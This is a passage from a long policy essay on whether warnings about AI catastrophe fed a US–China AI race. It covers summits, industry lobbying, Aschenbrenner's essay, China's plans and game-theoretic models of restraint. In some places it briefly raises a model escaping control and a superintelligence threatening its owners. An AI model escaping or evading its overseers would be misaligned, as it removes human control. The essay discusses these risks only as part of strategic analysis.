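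The sums announced at Paris were much larger, but Macron gave a different reason for them. He compared the €109 billion to Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centers that companies had announced with Trump three weeks earlier. The day before the Stargate announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a reported fraction of the cost. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Politicians were citing their rivals' money and models, and the summit gave them an audience for their own announcements. Some companies would have invested anyway and waited for the summit to announce it.

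A US executive order fits the backfire claim better. Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, and it required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Its use of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is close to what the Copenhagen School means by extraordinary measures. Biden was already worried about AI, and an aide told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to his worries. But the order also required officials to write a national security memorandum, which Biden signed in October 2024. It directed military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and made American leadership in AI a policy goal.

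Within a year, an order prompted partly by fear of AI had led to a plan for using more of it against rivals. The warnings probably sped up the plan, but they didn't create the demand for it. The Pentagon had run a center for military AI since 2018, and the agencies would have wanted to use language models regardless of how safe people thought they were. The warnings also led to some precautions, since the memorandum directed the American safety institute to test new models for dangerous abilities.

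The chip controls of November 2026 raise a similar problem. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Afterward, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Here an official did cite the danger of AI to the nation as a reason to stay ahead. But he meant cyberattacks, not extinction, and Washington had been tightening these controls for four years, whether or not a summit was near.

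Meetings can also do harm by leaving a rival out. In mid-November the United States and nine other countries reportedly signed a declaration on AI. Asked on November 16 whether this would affect the coming Trump–Xi meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed circles around it, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The complaint was partly for show, but when a group of countries meets to coordinate on AI without China, Beijing has a reason to think that it is the target. This harm comes from who is invited, so governments could avoid it without giving up summits or warnings.

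The summits may still have affected the race, but this is hard to test because nearly every country with a sizable AI industry attended, leaving few others for comparison. The known effects are fairly small. Hosts announced investments that they mostly wanted for other reasons, and a safety order gave American security officials an occasion to write down what they already wanted. No military program or export control can be clearly traced to a summit, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek each set off a rush within weeks.

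### Did the scares of 2026 bring the two powers to talk?

On the opposite reading, the danger brought Washington and Beijing together. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, and Chow reports that this increased high-level concern in both countries. The two governments agreed on AI talks at the Beijing summit the following month.

More warnings came before Trump and Xi met on September 24. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned in protest at what he saw as recklessness, and a senior safety researcher at the company who estimated a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also scaled back development. On September 23, company heads briefed the UN Security Council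 on the risks. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had said AI was at the top of the agenda because of concern about catastrophic risks.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and agreed to a trade truce, but reached no agreement on AI. Seven months later, the same two leaders agreed to talk about AI safety. As with Khrushchev and the limited test ban, something had changed their minds about what was worth discussing, and Mythos is an obvious candidate.

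But the trade truce had also improved relations in those months, and both leaders wanted summits that produced agreements. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place within the eighth round of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side. An AI dialogue required neither country to give anything up, and it would have been a natural addition to a trade agreement even if nobody had been very frightened. Biden and Xi had also started AI talks without any comparable incident.

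Better relations explain why the two governments were talking, but not as easily why they chose an incident channel, which trade negotiators do not usually ask for. The Chinese commentary on the November agenda says that both countries would need to know at once if a model got out of control or escaped. Bessent likewise spoke of guarding against shared risks and keeping human judgment in command. The incidents and warnings probably shaped what the two governments agreed to, even if the thaw made agreement possible.

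It is unclear whether fear produced any restraint. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on the models it builds. In July 2026 Trump said that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period", and in September he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Only the companies slowed down in 2026, and when Amodei announced Anthropic's slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

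### What supporters and skeptics expect of the dialogue

Supporters mostly have modest hopes for the dialogue. Greminger thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to get rivals to talk, and favors a light agreement on definitions of extreme risk and minimum safeguards over heavy regulation. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want officials to get used to talking to each other before an emergency. This seems sensible, because an official is unlikely to believe an alarming message from a counterpart they have never spoken to. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that experts from both countries have also been meeting unofficially at think tanks and universities. Scientists did much the same at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War.

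Other supporters of the dialogue have reasons that should make Beijing uneasy. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in China, told an audience in July that talks would show how China was developing AI and where it was failing. Without them, she said, the United States would lose the chance to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may help win support for the dialogue in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say very little during the talks.

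The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the two governments both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both also value AI for global competition. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks cooperation could begin with sharing limited technical information that isn't sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hold up even that. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that without agreement on what counts as an incident and how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The 1963 hotline had no formal threshold either, but leaders at the time had a fairly clear idea of what might start a nuclear war, while leaders today have no comparable understanding of AI accidents.

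The two countries also disagree about where such talks belong. The Chinese foreign ministry welcomes the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump rejects strong regulation of any kind. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the year's three summits while Xi had gained stature. An American politician who agrees could attack the AI dialogue as one more concession to China.

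The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, calls the channel a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two governments to next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system. That would be much harder to negotiate, because a requirement before release could delay a product, while a company can report an accident without changing how it builds its models. Each government would also want a way to check that the other's companies were complying.

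## How the story of a US–China AI race took hold

American executives and officials had been describing an AI race with China for most of a decade before Trump and Xi agreed to talk about safety. Critics of AI warnings partly blame the people who gave them for this story, which presents AI more as a prize that a rival might win than as a danger to everyone. Whether that is fair depends on who told the story first and whether it also persuaded officials who thought the warnings were nonsense.

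### From a Chinese plan to an American one

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the plan also promised a "safer, more comfortable and convenient society," but American defense circles noticed the 2030 goal. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and a think tank described an AI contest at least as important as the space race.

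In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* investigation recounted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The story became official advice in 2021. The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress should concern all Americans. It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with AI companies and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. After ChatGPT came out, some of President Biden's advisers began to worry about who would reach AGI first. Two Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation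 with senior Biden officials had come back to China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the line "Nothing else matters," which was the reporters' summary of those conversations and not an official's statement.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says that three American administrations have all assumed that China is the main rival. But they disagreed about what winning meant. Biden's advisers wanted to reach AGI before China did. Trump's priority, according to Phenomenal World (2025), was to export American chips and models around the world. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a strategy paper from the Washington consultancy American Global Strategies, likewise describes a race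 for global adoption. A race to sell software has no end point, and coming second in it means lost sales, so this story is much less frightening than the one Biden's advisers believed.

### Contracts and lighter rules

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the fullest study of who promoted the story. It traces how technology companies used the race to argue for military partnerships, export controls and less regulation. Liu's companion article in Transformer draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions to the government and interviews. The article names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, as an influence on Biden's policy. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of it more credible but is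 a reason to treat the criticism of its opponents with some care.

Companies that sold to the military had an interest in the story. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after Trump's second inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War." Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose head made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. These sums show a motive, but they don't show that talk of China won the contracts, since an army would want good software whoever its rivals were.

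Other companies cited competition with China to argue for fewer rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to national rivalry. One of them instead cautioned senators against copying China's regulations. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan, and gave competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

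*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying argument that every month of extra speed does more for national security than removing any danger through oversight would. This is true only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies appreciably, and racing without them makes the country safer. Abiri disputes all three and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That is good evidence that a lead doesn't last, but a supporter of deregulation could reply that when the gap is so small, even a short delay might lose the lead.

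### What the story did to regulation

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Opponents warned on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the race argument may not have been the reason. He did not mention China in his veto message, and objected mainly that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them.

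The race argument failed outright in 2025. The House of Representatives voted in May to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2026) notes that California and New York have since enacted AI laws.

The evidence that the story mattered is stronger for May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials, who drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that mostly directed agencies to strengthen their own defenses. It also invited developers to let the government examine powerful models before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House canceled the signing ceremony about three hours before Trump was due to sign the order,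 when some company heads were already flying to Washington.

David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly argued that voluntary review could harden into licensing, slow American companies and hand China the lead. Trump then told reporters that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead." Semafor named Elon Musk and Zuckerberg among those who had persuaded the White House, although PYMNTS reports that Musk denied applying pressure. OpenAI, which had used the China argument so freely a year earlier, supported the order. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) offered a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was something "doomers wanted." (Doomers is a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.)

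The delay lasted twelve days. On June 2 Trump issued a version of the order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The draft had apparently allowed 90, so the lobbying probably shortened the government's testing time, but it did not stop the order.

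By September much of the industry wanted to slow down, but Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help with the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The companies had spent years making this argument to politicians and could not easily retract it. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety but announced a voluntary accord with six American companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In December his AI task force and the companies set deadlines under the accord, including one at the end of that month for hiring outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Fear of losing to China seems to have done more to keep federal safety measures voluntary than to prevent them.

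### Aschenbrenner's essay and Futerman's reply

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on controlling future AI systems. He extrapolated from past growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concluded that AGI was plausible by 2027. He argued that huge numbers of AI systems doing research could then compress a decade of progress into a year or less and produce superintelligence. In his view, the first country to get there would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, even nuclear-armed ones. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to realize this and try to steal American models. He therefore wanted much tighter security at the laboratories, a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity, and eventually a government project.

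Aschenbrenner also worried about losing control of superintelligence, and he saw that as a reason to hurry. He argued that a lead of one or two years would give America time to pause and fix safety problems at the critical moment, while a lead of a month or two would not. His essay is one example of what the backfire claim predicts, a warning about AI that becomes an argument for racing.

Futerman replies that the essay helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes. Of its seven uses of the word "existential," he counts only one that clearly refers to the risk AI poses to humanity, and three that refer to an "existential race" with China. If American officials come to believe they are in such a race, he argues, they will act in ways that make Chinese officials believe it too. Futerman also doubts that a government would ever use its lead to work on safety. The Manhattan Project carried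 on after Germany's bomb program had failed, and in the late 1950s Americans feared a "missile gap" when they were ahead. He also complains that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in a few words and then used the race to argue that a pause was impossible.

Futerman also argues that if AGI needs a trillion-dollar effort, it may come only if somebody persuades a state that its survival is at stake. By trying to persuade one, Aschenbrenner was, on this argument, shortening the timeline he was forecasting.

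Later events have weakened this last argument. American companies have poured hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers without a state project, because they expect to make money. Their spending is the best support for the main reply to Futerman, that military and commercial incentives would have produced a race whatever anyone wrote. The dates also support that reply, since China's plan, the 2021 commission and the first chip controls all came before the essay, and the Pentagon's annual request for AI money had already risen from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* goes further and argues that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

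But an incentive to build AI quickly is not a reason to treat second place as fatal, since a company that comes second in a profitable market can still do well. The essay added the claim that a country could not, and it reached a national security audience when that audience was receptive. Five months later, a congressional commission on China recommended a crash program to acquire AGI. The essay may have influenced the recommendation, although Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners who promoted the idea, also advised the head of Palantir.

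The essay has also found Chinese readers. A Sina Finance column by 余华莘 (2026) summarizes its forecasts, including a national contest over chips and power. However, the column is about threats to human survival and adds that safety measures lag seriously behind. One column is weak evidence of what officials think, but 余华莘, at least, did not come away wanting China to race.

### How much did people worried about catastrophe add?

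The three sources of the story overlap. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and the fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it invested in chips, energy and data centers. Amodei runs a company that competes for customers and government work. Internet Governance Project (2026) observes that many leading figures want to believe both that AI may escape control, which is a reason to slow down, and that America must beat China, which is a reason to speed up.

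In 2018, the story's main promoters were contractors, companies and defense officials. People worried about AI catastrophe did not start the story, and they were among the first to criticize it. That year *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written by researchers who study catastrophic risks, warned that race rhetoric could encourage corner-cutting and conflict.

The worried group mattered more in the Biden years, when three of its ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. Transformer describes how funding and staffing spread these ideas. Open Philanthropy funded two research centers that advised the government, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in federal agencies and congressional offices. Jason Matheny, who helped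 prepare the chip controls of October 2022, had once researched existential risk at Oxford. But he had also run a research agency for the intelligence services, and his colleagues on the controls had ordinary strategic reasons to want China to have fewer advanced chips, so his career history can't show which concern drove the policy.

Amodei gave the clearest statement of the combined view. In a 2024 essay, he proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly while limiting its rivals' access to chips, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they accepted its terms. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, pointed out that Chinese leaders could read such proposals and conclude that falling behind meant permanent subjugation. They would then have reason to do whatever it took to catch up, or to disrupt production of the chips America depends on. Werner's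 evidence that this was already happening is weaker. It includes a $47.5 billion Chinese semiconductor fund announced in May 2024, but that fund was the third in a series that had begun a decade earlier.

When Trump took office in 2025, he brought in advisers who had little regard for this group. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If the race story had depended on worries about catastrophe, it should have weakened under these advisers. Instead, the Action Plan opened with it, and a few months into 2026 people were using it to argue against an order that "doomers wanted."

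So the worried group probably added little to the belief that there was a race. It added more to the belief that losing would be irreversible, which helped shape American chip policy for two or three years. That harm is real, but narrower than the backfire claim implies. Most of it came from the recommendation that democracies should build the dangerous technology first, which many of the people who warned about extinction never made. Amodei had moved some way from it by September 2026. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes his essay calling for a slowdown, in which he wanted to "coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible."

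A defender of the backfire claim can fairly answer that the recommendation was persuasive because of the warning, since officials would hardly have cared who got AGI first if nobody had told them how powerful it would be. But investors and company heads were also telling them that, in more flattering terms.

### What China seems to want

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If it were, the story of a race would be describing the facts and could not be blamed for causing one. China's published plans mostly support the paper's conclusion. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to raise growth and cope with an aging population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country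 will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, technologies that a country can profit from without getting them first.

Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Transformer compared the AI developer Zhipu's total funding, about $2 billion at the time, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI. Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which one would expect it to do if it were leading a push for AGI. Prominent Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zhu Songchun doubt that language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

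People who think China is racing can reasonably reply that its low spending may reflect a shortage of chips and capital more than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power with the resources they have. If so, they might bet differently once they had more. Centralized computing is also a poor test of whether a country is racing, because both governments can leave AI development to companies. Washington hasn't centralized computing either, and few people doubt that America is racing.

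Chinese companies are ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal, announced 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) of investment over three years, and later that year described a path to superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea." The state-owned Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing over five years. The government has also told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid traveling to the United States, which suggests it considers their knowledge strategic.

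China's results are impressive for the money. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, were Chinese. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* adds that China has spent years building telecommunications networks and data centers abroad, which could give its models a ready market. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson treats the US–China race as real and barely controlled.

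This is strong evidence that China is competing hard to build, use and sell advanced AI. It is much weaker evidence that the Chinese government believes in a decisive strategic advantage, which would leave the loser at the winner's mercy. That belief makes the race so dangerous because a country that holds it can't accept a safety rule that delays it by a few months, although a country pursuing growth and influence could.

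American talk may still be pushing Beijing toward the second view. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University, says in *Beyond the AI Race* that the race story leads each government to see even the other's precautions as strategic moves. Both accounts describe damage from talk about winning, not from warnings about AI itself.

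Chinese officials have meanwhile been paying more attention to the danger. A national safety framework published in September 2026 names loss of control as a risk, according to 张's (2026) interview *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"). In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

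The essay may express only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing down. It appeared three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when Beijing had reason to look responsible. Still, the party's journal presented the intelligence explosion, the same idea Aschenbrenner used to argue for an American sprint, as a threat to everyone.

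## Do threats or reassurance work better in the US–China AI rivalry?

If Chinese leaders mainly fear falling behind, the United States might slow the race by reassuring them. If they want to dominate and are waiting until they are able to, reassurance could help them do it. American officials have to choose a policy without knowing which is true, and Chinese officials have the same problem with the United States.

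### The spiral and deterrence models

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out these two possibilities in a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. An MIT course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), explains them as opposite mistakes. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival to improve its behavior. The rival becomes frightened or angry and arms faster, and the first state decides its punishment was too mild. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions for the same reason. The rival takes them for weakness and demands more, and when the first state finally threatens to fight, the rival doesn't believe it.

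*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives examples of both mistakes. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured a Senate committee that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors. He said any country that complained should remember the biblical warning that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. A government that reasons like this will treat every objection to its weapons as proof of hostile plans. The British made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. They treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War.

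The MIT handout suggests that threats are safest against a state that is an aggressor and knows it. It also suggests that concessions are more dangerous when the rival is strong, and when they add to the rival's power, because the rival can then take things that were previously out of reach. For AI, this means that conceding chips and trained models is riskier than sharing information about accidents.

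The two models may also fit different parts of the same rivalry, so knowing what Beijing wants in Taiwan wouldn't settle what it wants from AI. China wants to change the status quo over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, but it regards its claim as legitimate. According to the handout, standing firm can be more dangerous against a government that believes in its own claim.

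### Whether attack beats defense, and whether anyone can tell them apart

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending, and when a rival can't tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid coasts and seize colonies. Germany therefore had reason to worry about them whatever Britain intended.

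On the first condition, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* collects several reasons to think that AI could favor attackers. It might help them invent biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a defense that stops nearly all incoming missiles. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them, and others expect spying to keep any lead short. AI can also find and fix the software flaws that attackers would use.

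Nobody knows whether AI will favor attack or defense, but what governments believe may matter more than which it does. A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case of attack beating defense, since whoever has it can disarm everyone else before they respond. People who predict such an advantage are therefore telling the country in second place that waiting is too dangerous. Even if the prediction is wrong, it could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

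The United States had a similar dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the country was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters answered, in a passage Jervis quotes, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." A country that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does. The AI dispute is largely over how many months behind a country can be and still have that time.

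AI also does badly on the second condition. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner fix or exploit them, and the same data center can train a customer service assistant or a system for planning air strikes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept that, for this reason, treaties on military AI in general are unlikely to work. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out, because it would need the largest data centers and the economy would not yet depend on it.

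This seems too hopeful. The companies that say they want to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and use the same kinds of chips for both. An inspector could count the chips in a building without learning whether the next training run was an ordinary product upgrade. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make superintelligence projects harder to detect.

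### A game with a danger and a prize

A 1903 British army memorandum recommended building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain alone, Russia alone, or both built one, but Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Arguments for winning the AI race often leave out the possibility that neither country races, so it helps to write down all four outcomes.

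Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. Without a catastrophe, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets *V* and the other gets 0. If either country races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *r*, and both get −10 instead. The expected payoff from racing alone is therefore (1 − *r*)*V* − 10*r*, and the same adjustment applies to racing together and to holding back while the other races.

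| Prize *V* | Risk *r* | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | −1.2 | −2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 3 | 4.4 | −1.2 | −2 |

With a prize of 5 and a risk of 0 or 0.1, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would prefer mutual restraint. When the risk rises to 0.2, racing alone yields only 2, so a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stopped alone would reduce its payoff from −1.2 to −2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit.

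Now suppose that the warning that raised the risk to 0.2 also convinced officials that the prize was worth 8. Racing alone has an expected payoff of 4.4, and restraint fails again. In general, mutual restraint is stable when *r* is greater than (*V* − 3)/(*V* + 10), which is about 13% for a prize of 5 and 28% for a prize of 8. A warning that raises officials' estimate of the risk from 10% to 20% therefore leaves restraint stable only if they still value the prize at less than 6.25. If restraint was already stable, a warning that raises the perceived value of the prize too much can make it unstable.

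Restraint also requires trust. With a prize of 5 and a risk of 0.2, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If officials believe that holding back alone would mean subjugation, worth −5 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 83%. Warnings about China therefore have a different effect from warnings about AI. Fear of Chinese domination makes it much harder to reach the trust an agreement needs, though it does not make the agreement less stable once that trust exists.

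Frightening only one government isn't enough to prevent a race. If Washington puts the risk at 0.2 and Beijing puts it at 0.1, Beijing will race, and if Washington knows this, it will race too.

The game assumes that two countries racing are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer doubled the risk from 0.2 to 0.4, the payoff from racing together would be −3.4, which is worse than holding back alone. With a prize of 8, each country would want to race only if the other held back. This is the game of Chicken. Jervis explains that each side in Chicken tries to convince the other that it will not stop. Pretending not to understand the danger is a standard tactic. A government could therefore gain by publicly dismissing the risks of AI even if its officials believed in them.

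### What the published models assume

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, a race would be extremely dangerous for the country that entered it. Its rivals might attack its data centers to stop it. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. And the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

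Chinese spying could erase an American lead in AI, but if China could not steal the American model, it would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid an attack: China might not realize what superintelligence could do, the American project might stay secret, or China might expect to win the race. If China is unaware, the United States has no reason to hurry. A project that large is unlikely to stay secret, and a race that China expects to win leaves no time for safety.

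They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This supports their view that inspections could be good enough even if they were far from perfect. But the result depends on mutual restraint being worth much more than racing alone, and a government that valued winning the race more highly would not accept that assumption.

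The same paper gives an example of why a frightened government might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build it. Unlike a speech about extinction, an agreement that stopped both countries would remove both dangers.

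In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, so restraint here means going more slowly rather than stopping. The first country to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c*.

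The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a stag hunt when it is smaller. For example, if being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the slower country wins a quarter of the time, a country gains 2 by accelerating alone, before counting the shared cost. Restraint is therefore stable if that cost is more than 2. Sharing the benefits of AGI would help by raising *B*, which leaves less to gain from being first.

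Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with a probability *p* in each round that AGI does not arrive. Countries meanwhile earn ordinary profits from AI, worth *C* if both keep to the baseline pace and *F* to a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

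The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 0.05 if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and 1 if it has a 50% chance. Telling officials that AGI is close therefore gives more weight to the part in square brackets. That makes them keener to race if they think the prize is larger than the danger, and makes restraint easier if they think the danger is larger. Warnings often combine a short timeline with a high estimate of the danger, but officials who accept only the timeline may become more eager to race.

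The most detailed treatment of a moratorium comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1, *W* is the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1, and *C* is the cost of catastrophe. Their σ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. A country will keep to a mutual pause if

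*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1,

where *L* is the chance that its rival would win if both paused.

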